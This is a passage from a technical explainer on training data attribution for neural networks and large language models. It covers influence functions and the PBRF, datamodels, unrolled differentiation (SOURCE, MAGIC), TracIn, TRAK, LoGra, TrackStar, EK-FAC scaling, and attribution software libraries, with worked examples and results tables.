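| Assume a constant rate of change | 27.5 | Linearisation error: 1.5 |
| Solve approximately | 27.5 | Solver error: 0 |

The differences can partly cancel. Here they add up to 7.5, but the estimate ends only 2.5 away from retraining.

Bae and colleagues measured each difference as the average distance between two networks' outputs on the training data, across 20 trials that each removed one random example. Output scale varies between models, so the figures can be compared only within a row.

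| Model and data | Warm-start | Proximity | Non-convergence | Linearisation | Solver |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, cancer data | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Two hidden layers, MNIST | 0.208 | 0.006 | 0.211 | 0.000 | 0.001 |
| AlexNet, MNIST | 13.403 | 0.001 | 0.118 | 0.000 | 0.013 |
| ResNet-20, MNIST | 4.433 | 4.061 | 4.940 | 0.001 | 0.002 |
| Two-layer language model | 57.926 | 30.756 | 61.675 | 5.002 | 3.316 |

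The three gaps together account for almost all of the discrepancy in every neural network, but in unequal shares. In AlexNet, nearly all of it comes from the starting point. Of the models in the table, only the small language model has sizeable errors, and they make up just about a twentieth of the total discrepancy.

Stronger damping keeps the parameters close to their original values, which reduces both errors but widens the proximity gap. Removing more examples at once sharply increases the linearisation error.

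### The proximal Bregman response function

After the three gaps, what remains is the quantity that an influence function does approximate. Bae and colleagues call it the proximal Bregman response function, or PBRF:

$$\theta_{\text{PBRF}}(\epsilon)=\arg\min_\theta\;\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}D_i\big(f_\theta(x_i),f_{\theta^s}(x_i)\big)\;-\;\epsilon\,L(z,\theta)\;+\;\frac{\lambda}{2}\|\theta-\theta^s\|^2$$

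The first term keeps the model's predictions on the training data close to what they were when training stopped. It uses the Bregman divergence, which is the loss at the new prediction minus the value that a tangent drawn at the old prediction would give:

$$D_i(y,y^s)=L_i(y)-L_i(y^s)-\nabla L_i(y^s)^{\top}(y-y^s)$$

If the loss is convex in the model's outputs, the divergence is zero at the old prediction and never negative. For squared error it is $(y-y^s)^2$, which doesn't depend on the true labels. For the usual classification loss, the first term amounts to training the model on its own predicted probabilities instead of the labels.

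The second term pushes the model away from fitting the example $z$, and $\epsilon=1/n$ corresponds to removing it. The third is the damping penalty. For the incomes, the whole objective is

$$(\theta-35)^2-\tfrac15(\theta-80)^2+0.2\,(\theta-35)^2$$

which is lowest at 26.

The link to influence functions takes a short calculation. At $\epsilon=0$ the minimum is $\theta^s$, even if training stopped early, because the first and third terms are both zero there. At the minimum for any other small $\epsilon$, the slope of the objective must also be zero. Differentiating that condition with respect to $\epsilon$, as in the original derivation of the influence function, gives

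$$(G+\lambda I)\,\frac{d\theta}{d\epsilon}\Big|_{\epsilon=0}=\nabla L(z,\theta^s),\qquad G=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}J_i^{\top}H_iJ_i$$

$J_i$ contains the derivatives of the outputs for example $i$ with respect to the parameters, and $H_i$ is the curvature of the loss with respect to those outputs. $G$ is the Gauss-Newton Hessian. The full Hessian also has a term for the network's curvature, but in the PBRF that term is multiplied by the difference between the loss's gradients at the new and old predictions, which is zero at $\theta^s$. When the loss is convex in the outputs, $G$ has no negative curvature, so any positive damping $\lambda$ makes $G+\lambda I$ invertible.

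Setting $\epsilon=1/n$ and assuming a constant rate of change gives

$$\theta\approx\theta^s+\frac1n(G+\lambda I)^{-1}\nabla L(z,\theta^s)$$

This is the damped influence estimate with the Gauss-Newton Hessian in place of the ordinary one. In the income example, $G$ is 2 and the gradient is −90, so the guess moves by $-90/(5\times2.4)=-7.5$.

On a tenth of MNIST, Bae and colleagues compared influence-function estimates of the change in test loss with the changes produced by retraining and by minimising the PBRF objective.

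| Network | Spearman, retraining from scratch | Spearman, PBRF | Pearson, PBRF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two hidden layers | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| LeNet | 0.12 | 0.52 | 0.93 |
| AlexNet | −0.08 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | −0.07 | 0.77 | 0.98 |
| ResNet-20 | −0.06 | 0.76 | 0.81 |

The sample is small, but the contrast is too large to be due to chance. LeNet's ranking agrees only moderately with the PBRF. For the network with two hidden layers, an appendix gives 0.91 instead of 0.99.

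### An accurate answer to a different question

Bae and colleagues conclude that influence functions accurately estimate a different quantity from the one people assumed, and are not inherently fragile. They suggest judging new estimation methods against the PBRF instead of retraining.

For someone studying a finished model, the PBRF has an advantage over continued training because it leaves out the effect of training for longer. Bae and colleagues checked this another way, by continuing training once with the example and once without it, then adding the difference between the two sets of parameters to the original model. In the income example, this gives $35+(30-40)=25$, close to the PBRF's 26. On MNIST, the Spearman correlation with influence estimates calculated using the ordinary Hessian rose from −0.14 for simple continued training to 0.53, compared with 0.81 for the PBRF. Extra training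 therefore explains a good part of the mismatch.

Some uses of influence estimates don't depend on how well they match retraining. When Bae and colleagues gave a tenth of the MNIST training images random labels, checking the fifth of the images with the highest PBRF self-influence found more than 80% of the wrong labels, compared with about 20% expected from checking a random fifth. They did not compare this with checking the images with the highest training loss, a stronger baseline that Koh and Liang had used.

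But many people who compute influence scores want to know how the model would have turned out if it had been trained without the example. A developer deciding which data to leave out of the next model, for instance, will train that model from scratch. The PBRF can be badly misleading for this purpose. In the fruit-price example, the trained model fits the pear exactly, so removing the pear changes nothing in the PBRF objective and its influence is zero, even though the model can predict the price of pears only because it was trained on that example.

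The high correlations with the PBRF are also less impressive than they look, because Bae and colleagues constructed the PBRF so that the influence estimate would be its first-order approximation. Agreement shows that the linearisation and the solver work well, but not that the PBRF is worth estimating. Their account of why the estimates fail to match retraining is convincing, but it doesn't make the estimates any better at predicting what retraining would do.

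The PBRF is still a common reference point. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of neural networks, has a section on it. *Groups Don't Move as One* (Choi, Heo and colleagues, 2026) uses it to test estimates for groups of examples. Choi and colleagues point out that a group's total effect can be close to zero because its members have little effect or because large effects cancel. In the income example, the person who earns 40 has an estimated effect of zero on the query, a sixth person who earns 30. The other four people also have a combined estimated effect of zero, because their effects cancel. Choi and colleagues' correction, which divides a group into clusters and reweights them, predicts the PBRF better than a plain sum does, but that doesn't mean it also predicts retraining better.

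### Learning from many retrained models

The effects of retraining can also be learned from retraining itself. The researcher trains many models on random subsets of the data, records each model's output for the query, and fits a formula that predicts the output from the list of examples in the subset. Ilyas, Park and colleagues called such formulas datamodels in a 2022 paper of that name. The simplest kind is linear:

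$$\hat f(S)=b+\sum_{i\in S}\tau_i$$

Here $S$ is the subset, $b$ is a constant, and $\tau_i$ is the score of example $i$. Regression finds the scores that best fit the recorded outputs. The method requires no gradients or assumptions about minima, so it works for any kind of model.

The drawback of datamodels is that they require training many models. In *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation*, Bae, Lin and colleagues (2024) tried a simpler, related method on FashionMNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing. For each example, the method takes the average result of the models trained without it and subtracts the average result of the models trained with it. They trained 512 models, each on half of the data, and left the method out of their other experiments because it needed too much computation.

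The scores also depend on the size of the subsets. If we train on every subset of three of the five incomes, the average loss for the sixth person is 280 lower for subsets without the person who earns 80 than for subsets with them. Removing the same person from the full set of five lowers the loss by only 100, because each person has a larger effect in a smaller subset.

Retrained models can also test methods that never use them to calculate scores. One such test is the linear datamodeling score, which Hong and colleagues used to compare deeper and shallower networks:

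$$\text{LDS}=\rho\Big(\big[\hat f(S_1),\dots,\hat f(S_m)\big],\;\big[\bar f(S_1),\dots,\bar f(S_m)\big]\Big)$$

Here $\rho$ is the Spearman correlation over the random subsets $S_1$ to $S_m$. The predictions $\hat f(S_j)$ come from adding up attribution scores, and $\bar f(S_j)$ is the output after retraining on subset $j$, usually averaged over several runs. The influence estimates for the five incomes, calculated at the full minimum of 40, give these predictions for four subsets:

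| People removed | Predicted loss for the query | Loss after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Earn 20 and 30 | 220 | 400 |
| Earn 30 and 40 | 140 | 178 |
| Earn 80 and 30 | −20 | 0 |
| Earn 80 and 40 | −60 | 11 |

Only the last two are in the wrong order, so the score is 0.8. Two of the predicted losses are negative, which is impossible for a squared error, but the score depends only on the ranking.

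For their own tests, Bae and colleagues drew 100 random subsets per task and trained 5 to 100 models on each, or 500 to 10,000 models per task. They averaged the score over up to 2,000 queries. Every method they tested did much worse when each subset left out only one example, probably because of random variation between training runs.

Testing on large random subsets avoids that problem but measures the combined effect of many examples. Any one example has little effect on the result of training on a random half of the data, so a method could predict the combined effects well and still be wrong about the few examples it ranks highest. Bae and colleagues therefore added a second test. They removed the examples a method ranked highest for a query, retrained the model, and checked whether it now got that query wrong.

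### Following the training run

Datamodels treat training as a closed box. Unrolled differentiation instead follows an example's effect through every training step. Suppose that an example appears in the batch at step $k$, where it has the gradient $g_k$. For ordinary gradient descent, the method estimates the effect of removing the example on the final parameters as

$$\theta_{-z}-\theta\approx\sum_{k}\frac{\eta_k}{B}\,\delta_k\,\big(I-\eta_{T-1}H_{T-1}\big)\cdots\big(I-\eta_{k+1}H_{k+1}\big)\,g_k$$

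Here $\eta_k$ is the learning rate at step $k$, $B$ is the number of examples in a batch, $\delta_k$ is the number of times the example appears in batch $k$, and $H_k$ is the Hessian for that batch. Each factor in the product determines how much of an earlier change remains after one later step. If the learning rate times the curvature is 0.1, each step preserves 90% of the change, so 35% remains after ten steps. If it is 0.001, 99% remains after ten steps.

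Unlike the influence function, this calculation works even if the loss has no unique minimum or training never reached a minimum. It also distinguishes examples used at the start of training from those used at the end. But exact unrolling needs the parameters from every training step. According to Bae and colleagues, the largest model anyone had applied it to by 2024 had 300,000 parameters.

Their own method, SOURCE, replaces the full record with a few saved copies of the model, called checkpoints. It divides training into segments and assumes that the average gradient and Hessian stay the same within each one. In a direction with curvature $\sigma$, the steps of a segment then add up to a single factor that multiplies the gradient:

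$$\frac{1-e^{-\eta K\sigma}}{\sigma}$$

where $K$ is the number of steps in the segment. Each later segment shrinks the result by its own factor of $e^{-\eta K\sigma}$. With a learning rate of 0.1 and 100 steps, the factor compares with those of an influence function as follows.

| Curvature | Influence function, no damping | SOURCE, one segment | Influence function, damping of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
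| 1 | 1 | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 6.3 | 5.0 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 9.5 | 9.1 |

With one segment, SOURCE is therefore close to an influence function with damping of $1/(\eta K)$. This gives a better reason for damping than making a matrix invertible. In nearly flat directions, an undamped influence function predicts parameter changes that would take far longer than the training run, and damping shrinks them to roughly what could happen during the run.

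Bae and colleagues ran SOURCE with six checkpoints in three segments. This takes six times as much computation as an influence function based on EK-FAC, a compact approximation of the Gauss-Newton Hessian. Averaging the parameters within each segment reduces that to three times as much. They tested models of up to 120 million parameters on images, text and tables of numbers. When each method was limited to one training run, SOURCE had the highest linear datamodeling score on every task. When the methods could combine ten runs, it had the highest score on all but one.

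SOURCE helped most where the assumptions behind influence functions fail. On networks trained for only three epochs on partly corrupted data, SOURCE did better than TracIn, a simpler method that compares gradients at several checkpoints, and TracIn did better than influence functions. In another test, networks trained on one dataset and then on a second, and each method had to predict how removing data from the first stage would affect the final model. Influence functions cannot separate the stages, so Bae and colleagues had to pool the two datasets when testing that method. Language models also train in stages, though these experiments were much smaller.

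### The exact derivative and its cost

Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, avoid SOURCE's approximations and calculate the derivative of the whole training run exactly. Each training example has a weight $w_i$, which is 1 normally and 0 if someone removes the example. With the random choices in training fixed, the final output $f$ depends only on these weights, and MAGIC predicts

$$\hat f(w)=f(\mathbf 1)+\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{\partial f}{\partial w_i}\Big|_{w=\mathbf 1}(w_i-1)$$

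The method finds the derivatives by working backwards from the last training step to the first, adding up how much the weights affected the output through each step. It keeps only a few of the model's past states in memory and recreates the others by rerunning parts of training. Processing a run of $T$ steps takes about $T+T\log T$ steps.

Ilyas and Engstrom removed random subsets containing 1% of the training data and retrained. For a ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10, MAGIC had a linear datamodeling score of 0.96, while existing methods reached 0.25. For Gemma-2B, a two-billion-parameter language model they fine-tuned to follow instructions, MAGIC scored 0.97 and the existing methods did no better than chance. MAGIC also predicted the size of the changes accurately, whereas the other methods were off by orders of magnitude. Its scores fell as the removed subsets grew towards 20% of the data, because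 even an exact derivative gives only the initial rate of change.

These results show that the idea behind the influence function, a first-order estimate, can work in a deep network. The earlier failures came from the usual way of calculating it. But training must be smooth, which means that doubling a small change in an example's weight should roughly double its effect. Many standard training procedures are not smooth, and finding a smooth version can take work. Ilyas and Engstrom's simplest remedy is to train for a few hundred steps first and treat the result as the starting point, but then the method cannot account for the effect of data in those early steps.

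The other condition for using MAGIC is enough compute. Each query takes three to five times as much as training the model, so 50 queries take as much as 150 to 250 training runs. For a single query, MAGIC was much faster than EK-FAC influence functions and TRAK, but the compute those methods need hardly grows with the number of queries. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) points out that one calculation per query is enough to predict the effect of removing any subset of the training data. MAGIC therefore suits problems with few queries and many possible changes to the data. *GUILD* (2026) applies it to systems that learn by imitating demonstrations. The query is a measure of overall performance, and MAGIC estimates how each demonstration affects it. Tracing thousands of separate outputs of a large language model this way would take too much compute.

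Following the training run also introduces errors. *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) divides them into three kinds: a formula that doesn't match the actual training procedure, the first-order approximation, and hardware effects such as rounding, which turned out to be small.

The most important mismatch was the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into parameter changes. Many formulas assume plain gradient descent, but most modern models are trained with AdamW, which keeps running averages of past gradients and scales each parameter's steps separately. Removing an example changes those averages and therefore the later steps. Deng and colleagues derived a formula for AdamW and compared both it and the gradient descent formula with the measured effects of leaving an example out of a single training step. The table gives Spearman correlations.

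| Model | Learning rate | Formula for plain gradient descent | Formula for AdamW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network, MNIST | 0.001 | 0.015 | 0.090 |
| Convolutional network, MNIST | 0.00001 | 0.526 | 0.791 |
| GPT-2 | 0.0001 | 0.372 | 0.734 |
| GPT-2 | 0.00001 | 0.480 | 0.842 |
| Llama 3.2-1B | 0.000006 | 0.156 | 0.276 |
| Llama 3.2-1B | 0.0000005 | 0.330 | 0.665 |

The right formula helped in every case, but the percentage gains can be misleading. The largest, 500%, was for the convolutional network, which went from 0.015 to 0.090, still close to useless. The learning rate mattered at least as much as the formula. Large steps make the first-order approximation less accurate, and the error accumulates over the rest of training, so the estimates were best for examples used near the end of training. A low learning rate also changes the model less in a given number of steps, so part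 of the improvement may come from the problem being easier.

Llama's correlation of 0.276 is far below MAGIC's 0.97 for Gemma, but the tests differ. Deng and colleagues ranked the effects of single examples at single steps, while Ilyas and Engstrom ranked the effects of random subsets in training runs they had chosen to be smooth. Near-perfect prediction under those conditions does not guarantee good results for one example in an ordinary run.

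### One training run or all possible runs

MAGIC's scores also benefit from a change in the target. For the result $f$ of a single retraining run, Ilyas and Engstrom divide the expected squared error of any prediction $\hat f$ into two parts:

$$\mathbb E\big[(\hat f-f)^2\big]=\big(\hat f-\mathbb E[f]\big)^2+\operatorname{Var}(f)$$

A better attribution method can reduce the first part but not the second, which is the random variation between runs. Suppose that removing an example raises the average loss on a query by 0.01, while the loss varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.1. To measure the effect with a standard error of 0.005, we would need 800 runs with the example and 800 without it. According to Bae and colleagues, Nguyen, Seo and Oh (2023) found that this noise often hides the effect of removing a single example.

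Ilyas and Engstrom eliminate the second part by fixing the starting parameters and the order of the data. They then ask how this particular model would have turned out with different data, which is the natural question about a model that is already deployed. But the answer may not hold for another run, since an example could contribute to a mistake in one run and make no difference in the next. A developer who wants to improve future models needs to know the average effect. Running MAGIC with many random seeds and averaging the results would provide this, but it would multiply the computation again.

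An average can also hide an effect. Suppose that every training run that includes a certain example has a loss of 1 on the query, but without the example, half of the runs have a loss of 0 and half have a loss of 2. The average loss is 1 either way, so an attribution method that predicts averages gives the example a score of zero, even though removing it makes the loss unpredictable. Nguyen, Seo and Oh treat both the trained model and the attribution score as random quantities. The distributional attribution of Mlodozeniec and colleagues covers the whole range of outcomes, so it would count this change as an effect of the data.

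## How were influence functions scaled to large language models?

Estimating influence requires multiplying the query's gradient by the inverse Hessian and computing a gradient for every training example that might have mattered. Both take a great deal of compute for a large language model. LiSSA, the usual way to approximate the inverse Hessian product, can take thousands of steps per query, and each step takes at least as much compute as a gradient. Grosse and colleagues point out that computing the training gradients for a whole pretraining corpus would take as much compute as pretraining the model, which in 2023 cost millions of dollars. A simple search would repeat that work for every query.

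Grosse and colleagues reduced both computational demands enough to study a model with 52 billion parameters. Most later methods approximate curvature more crudely so that they can compute each training gradient once, compress it and store it. In this section, as in most papers on language models, helpful examples have positive scores, the reverse of Koh and Liang's convention.

### Curvature, one layer at a time

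To invert the Gauss-Newton Hessian, Grosse and colleagues started from K-FAC (Kronecker-factored approximate curvature), a method that Martens and Grosse introduced in 2015 to speed up training.

K-FAC exploits the structure of a layer's gradient. A layer multiplies its inputs, called activations, by a matrix of weights. For a single token, the gradient for the weight that connects input $j$ to output $i$ is simply $s_i a_j$, where $a_j$ is the activation and $s_i$ is the rate at which the loss changes with the output. For a language model, the Gauss-Newton entry for any two weights is the average product of their gradients. (The gradients must come from target tokens sampled from the model's own predictions, not from the training text.)

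K-FAC makes two approximations. It treats the layers as independent, so it sets every entry that links weights in different layers to zero and keeps one block per layer. Within a layer, it assumes that the activations vary independently of the output gradients. The average of their product is then the product of their averages:

$$G_{\text{layer}}\approx A\otimes S,\qquad A=\mathbb E[aa^{\top}],\quad S=\mathbb E[ss^{\top}]$$

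The Kronecker product, written $\otimes$, builds a large matrix by multiplying every entry of one small matrix by every entry of another. Inverting the large matrix only requires inverting the two small ones. If $V$ is the query's gradient for the layer, arranged in the same shape as the weights, the product of the inverse and this gradient is $S^{-1}VA^{-1}$.

A layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs has about 16.8 million weights. Its full block has a row and a column for each weight, or about $2.8\times10^{14}$ entries, which would fill more than a petabyte at four bytes each. Together, the matrices $A$ and $S$ have about 34 million entries and take up 134 megabytes.

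The independence assumption within a layer can be badly wrong. For example, if a single weight's activation and output gradient are both 2 on half of the data and both 0 on the other half, the true curvature is the average of 16 and 0, which is 8. K-FAC instead multiplies the average squared activation by the average squared gradient, which are both 2, and gets 4. If the activation and gradient were 2 on opposite halves of the data, the true curvature would be 0, but K-FAC would still give 4.

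EK-FAC, the eigenvalue-corrected version, reduces this error. It combines the eigenvectors of $A$ and $S$ into a set of directions for the whole layer, then measures the average squared gradient along each direction instead of inferring it from the two factors:

$$G_{\text{layer}}\approx (Q_A\otimes Q_S)\,\Lambda\,(Q_A\otimes Q_S)^{\top}$$

$Q_A$ and $Q_S$ contain the eigenvectors, and the diagonal matrix $\Lambda$ contains the measured values. The single weight has only one direction, so the correction recovers 8 or 0 exactly. In a real layer, the measured values are correct for the chosen directions, but the directions still depend on K-FAC's assumption.

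The correction also helps with a problem specific to text. A sequence's gradient is the sum of its tokens' contributions. If all 512 tokens of a sequence contributed the same gradient, the curvature would be 512 times as large as if their contributions were independent. Real text lies somewhere in between. Grosse and colleagues fitted $A$ and $S$ as though the tokens were independent, but measured $\Lambda$ from the gradients of whole sequences.

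Damping is easy to include because it just adds $\lambda$ to every value in $\Lambda$. Grosse and colleagues set $\lambda$ to a tenth of the average value in each layer's $\Lambda$.

EK-FAC needs a lot of memory. For a square layer, the eigenvectors and corrected values take three times as much space as the weights, and for a layer with 4,096 inputs and 16,384 outputs they take more than five times as much. For the largest models, Grosse and colleagues had to divide each layer's matrices into smaller blocks. Ignoring the links between layers is another drawback, since Hong and colleagues found that those links grow stronger in deeper networks. But the fitting happens only once per model, and each query then needs only a few matrix multiplications.

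Grosse and colleagues checked the estimates against the PBRF rather than against retraining, which would have taken too much compute and which influence functions do not closely approximate anyway. They used small networks, for which they could minimise the PBRF objective accurately, and a language model with 810 million parameters, for which they approximated the minimum with many training steps. EK-FAC's Pearson correlation with the PBRF was about as high as LiSSA's on every task, and both did better than a plain dot product between gradients. EK-FAC was also far faster for ten queries, even counting the time to fit it, because LiSSA has to start again for each query. These results are good evidence that EK-FAC can replace LiSSA, but Grosse and colleagues did not run the check on the 52-billion-parameter model. They also did not settle whether the PBRF captures the effects of training that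 people want to understand.

### Searching the training data

EK-FAC does nothing about the cost of the training gradients. Grosse and colleagues tried two ways to reduce it.

One shortcut was to compute gradients only for sequences that share words with the query. The researchers ranked the training sequences with TF-IDF, a text-search technique that gives more weight to rare tokens, and kept the top 10,000. With their formula, a shared token that occurs in 100 out of a million documents counts about 13 times as much as one that occurs in half of them. The filter saves much computation, but it discards sequences that resemble the query only in meaning, which may be the most interesting. When two queries have different influential sequences, it is also hard to tell whether the model or the filter is responsible.

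The alternative, query batching, searches unfiltered data and shares the computation among many queries. A training sequence's gradient is the same whatever the query, so one can compute it once, compare it with all the queries and discard it. This requires keeping all the query gradients in memory, where only a handful would normally fit. Grosse and colleagues therefore compressed each query's gradient matrices, after applying the inverse curvature, to rank 32. A layer of 4,096 by 4,096 weights then needs two matrices of 4,096 by 32, or 262,144 numbers instead of 16.8 million. The compressed gradients gave almost the same influence scores as the full ones, and hundreds of them fitted in memory.

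Even so, searching the whole corpus was still infeasible. Grosse and colleagues estimated from the distribution of scores in a sample that, for most queries, scanning about 5 million random sequences would find ten as influential as the top ten from the word-overlap filter. They scanned at least 10 million sequences of 512 tokens each, or about 5 billion tokens. The sequences they did not scan may well have included more influential ones.

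"Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions" (2023) scored only the multilayer perceptron (MLP) layers, which process each token separately and contain most of the parameters. It treated the attention layers, which move information between tokens, as fixed, so it could have missed influence that passes through them. The models it studied were smaller than the one behind the AI assistant whose replies served as queries. They were also only pretrained, so the scores cannot explain what fine-tuning contributed to those replies.

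### Leaving out curvature

TracIn avoids the Hessian altogether. Garima, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, derived it from a single training step. When gradient descent trains on example $z$ with a learning rate of $\eta$, the parameters move by $-\eta\nabla L(z)$. The loss on the query $q$ therefore falls by about $\eta\,\nabla L(q)\cdot\nabla L(z)$. TracIn adds up these reductions over every step that uses the example:

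$$\text{TracIn}(z,q)=\sum_{t:\,z_t=z}\eta_t\,\nabla L(q,\theta_t)\cdot\nabla L(z,\theta_t)$$

In the income example, suppose the guess has reached 35 and training takes one step on the person who earns 80, with a learning rate of 0.01. That person's gradient is −90. The gradient for the query, a sixth person who earns 30, is 10. TracIn gives $0.01\times10\times(-90)=-9$, so it predicts that the query's loss will rise by 9. The step actually moves the guess to 35.9 and raises the query's loss by 9.81, from 25 to 34.81. In a digit-recognition network with 240,000 parameters, Garima and colleagues found a Pearson correlation of 0.978 between the predicted and actual changes in loss at each step.

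Replaying every step is impractical, so the usual version of TracIn adds up the products at a few saved checkpoints and assumes that training used each example once between consecutive checkpoints. Barez and colleagues note that this may make the estimates less accurate. Garima and colleagues found that a single checkpoint from the middle of training agreed better with the step-by-step scores than the last one did, because gradients become small once the loss levels off. This is a concern for language models because most later methods use only the final checkpoint.

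Unlike leave-one-out retraining, TracIn divides the total fall in the query's loss among the training examples. Documents that repeat the same fact therefore each get credit for the steps in which they helped, credit that leave-one-out retraining can miss. But TracIn counts only the immediate effect of each step, while unrolled differentiation also counts later effects.

### Compressing the gradients

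Even without curvature, the training gradients take just as much computation and are too large to store. One gradient for a model with 8 billion parameters takes 16 gigabytes at 16-bit precision. Storing one for each of the 365 million passages in C4, a widely used collection of web text, would take nearly six exabytes. Researchers therefore compress the gradients by random projection, which multiplies a gradient of $p$ numbers by a random matrix to produce a much shorter list of $k$ numbers. Dot products between the short lists are roughly the same as between the original gradients.

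Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023), in *TRAK*, combined this with a simplification of the network. Near the trained parameters, a network's output changes almost linearly as the parameters change, so the network behaves somewhat like a logistic regression whose input features are the gradients. Park and colleagues could then apply the Newton step, which works well for logistic regression. With $\phi(q)$ as the query's compressed gradient and $\Phi$ as a table with one compressed training gradient per row, *Small-to-Large Generalization* (2025) gives the scores as

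$$\tau(q)=\phi(q)^{\top}(\Phi^{\top}\Phi)^{-1}\Phi^{\top}Q$$

The matrix $\Phi^{\top}\Phi$ replaces the Hessian and is only $k \times k$. $Q$ gives more weight to training examples that the model still gets wrong. Park and colleagues left out the Newton step's correction for leverage because they found that it did not improve the predictions. On a set of small photographs and a language task, TRAK predicted the results of retraining as well as datamodels did, with 100 to 1,000 times less computation. The largest language model in their tests had 300 million parameters.

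Too much compression can hide the influential examples. In a simplified setting, *Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong* (2026) finds that an example's influence on itself can shrink in proportion to $k/p$, the fraction of numbers the projection keeps, while the bound on scores between unrelated examples shrinks only in proportion to $\sqrt{k/p}$. If the projection keeps one number in a hundred, an example's influence on itself may become 100 times smaller, while the bound becomes only about ten times smaller.

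Keeping more numbers requires a larger projection matrix. Compressing the gradients of an 8-billion-parameter model to about 4,000 numbers would require a 128-terabyte matrix. Choe, Ahn and colleagues (2024), in *What is Your Data Worth to GPT?*, solved this problem with LoGra, which uses the same structure as K-FAC. A layer's gradient is a sum of products of activations and output gradients, so LoGra projects each of these separately and multiplies the results. For a layer of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, it could shorten both to 64 numbers and take their pairwise products to get 4,096. The two projection matrices have about 524,000 entries in total, compared to 69 billion for an ordinary projection to the same size. LoGra never has to build the full gradient, and it calculates the curvature directly from the compressed gradients.

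Choe and colleagues compared LoGra with EK-FAC on Llama3-8B-Instruct, a model from Meta, and a billion tokens of web text.

| | EK-FAC | LoGra |
|---|---|---|
| Disk space | 89 GB | 3.5 TB |
| Training gradients | Recomputed for each batch of queries | Computed once and stored |
| Pairs of query and training sequence scored per second | 12.2 | 79,004 |

At these speeds, scoring 256 queries with EK-FAC would take 11,300 hours on one A100, a data-centre graphics processor (GPU). LoGra would take about 60 hours to prepare the stored gradients and less than two hours to score the queries. The comparison probably exaggerates the difference, because EK-FAC handled only four queries at a time, and compressing the queries as Grosse and colleagues did would have allowed each training gradient to be used for many more. LoGra still has a clear advantage when new queries keep arriving.

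Choe and colleagues justify the compression by comparing it to damping, which already suppresses directions with little curvature. That argument best supports a version of LoGra that keeps the directions with the most curvature, and it gives weaker support to random projection. The high-curvature version did better than random projection on images but relatively poorly on a small language model, so they used random projection for the large ones.

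Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, added several corrections to the compressed gradients. Their method, TrackStar, turns each example's gradient into

$$G(z)=R^{-1/2}\,P\,\frac{\nabla L(z)}{\sqrt V}$$

and scores a training example by the cosine of the angle between its $G$ and the query's. $V$ is the average squared gradient of each parameter, which the optimiser tracks during training, and dividing by its square root stops a few parameters with very large gradients from dominating. $P$ is a random projection to 65,536 numbers, applied from two sides as in LoGra. $R$ is an approximate Hessian calculated from the compressed gradients.

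Chang and colleagues calculated $R$ from a mixture of training examples and queries. Their queries were statements of fact in a fixed form, such as "Carleton College is located in the following country: USA". Without the mixture, many top results merely resembled the template. Mixing in the queries makes $R$ reduce the weight of whatever they have in common, so the scores depend more on the particular college and country. A training passage's score for one query can therefore change when the other queries in the set change.

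Using the cosine removes the effect of a gradient's size. Suppose the query's $G$ is (1, 0), a long document's is (30, 40) and a short document's is (3, 0). The dot products are 30 and 3, so the long document ranks first. The cosines are 0.6 and 1, so the short document ranks first instead. Ranking by cosine prevents long, irrelevant documents from filling the results, but a document with a large gradient may in fact change the model more. The cosine is useful for ranking, but it doesn't estimate how much the loss would change.

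| Method | Stored for each training example | Curvature | Main omissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| EK-FAC | Nothing | Gauss-Newton, layer by layer | Links between layers |
| TracIn | Nothing, but several model checkpoints | None | Curvature and the effects of later training |
| TRAK | One randomly projected gradient | From the projected gradients | Detail lost in projection |
| LoGra | A projected gradient for each layer | From the projected gradients | Detail lost in projection and links between layers |
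| TrackStar | A corrected, projected gradient of length 1 | From the projected gradients of training data and queries | Detail lost in projection and the size of the gradient |

### Software and scale in 2026

Researchers can now run these methods with existing software libraries. Kronfluence implements K-FAC and EK-FAC. Bergson, from the research group EleutherAI, covers a wider range, including EK-FAC, TrackStar, SOURCE and MAGIC. It can store compressed gradients for later queries, or score a fixed set of queries while streaming through the training data, without storing or compressing gradients. *Bergson* (Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026) advises users to choose the method closest to exact unrolled differentiation that they have the compute to run. However, MAGIC and SOURCE need checkpoints saved during training, and the developers of models such as Llama and Qwen release only the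 final checkpoint. For these models, outsiders can therefore use the two methods only on fine-tuning they do themselves.

Quirke and colleagues also tested how large a model each library could handle on one machine with eight A100s. The third library, dattri, offers many methods but mainly suits small models.

| Library | Largest model, gradient dot product | Largest model, EK-FAC |
|---|---|---|
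| Bergson | 72 billion parameters | 14 billion |
| Kronfluence | 32 billion | 14 billion |
| dattri | 1.5 billion | 0.77 billion |

The gap between the columns largely reflects the memory that EK-FAC needs. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) instead used plain K-FAC on compressed gradients because EK-FAC's eigenvalue correction did not clearly improve their results. Their models were the size of GPT-2, so this may not hold for larger ones.

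A newer library, *dattri-LLM* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), reached 110 billion parameters on four H200s, a more recent GPU with more memory. It gained speed partly by choosing between two exact ways of representing a gradient, either in full or as separate activations and output gradients. For a 512-token sequence and a layer of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, the separate form takes 4.2 million numbers, a quarter of what the full gradient takes. Beyond 2,048 tokens, the full gradient is smaller. Comparing two gradients in the separate form also requires comparing every token of one sequence with every token of the other, so the software estimates the resources each option needs for each layer and operation. Across the methods tested, it was on average 3.2 times as fast as the fastest competing library.

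But the 110-billion-parameter run was a speed test on 512 sequences, about 262,000 tokens. The size of the model and the amount of data searched have to be considered together:

| Work | Largest model | Data searched |
|---|---|---|
| Grosse and colleagues, 2023 | 52 billion parameters | At least 10 million pretraining sequences |
| Choe and colleagues, 2024 | 8 billion | 1 billion tokens of web text |
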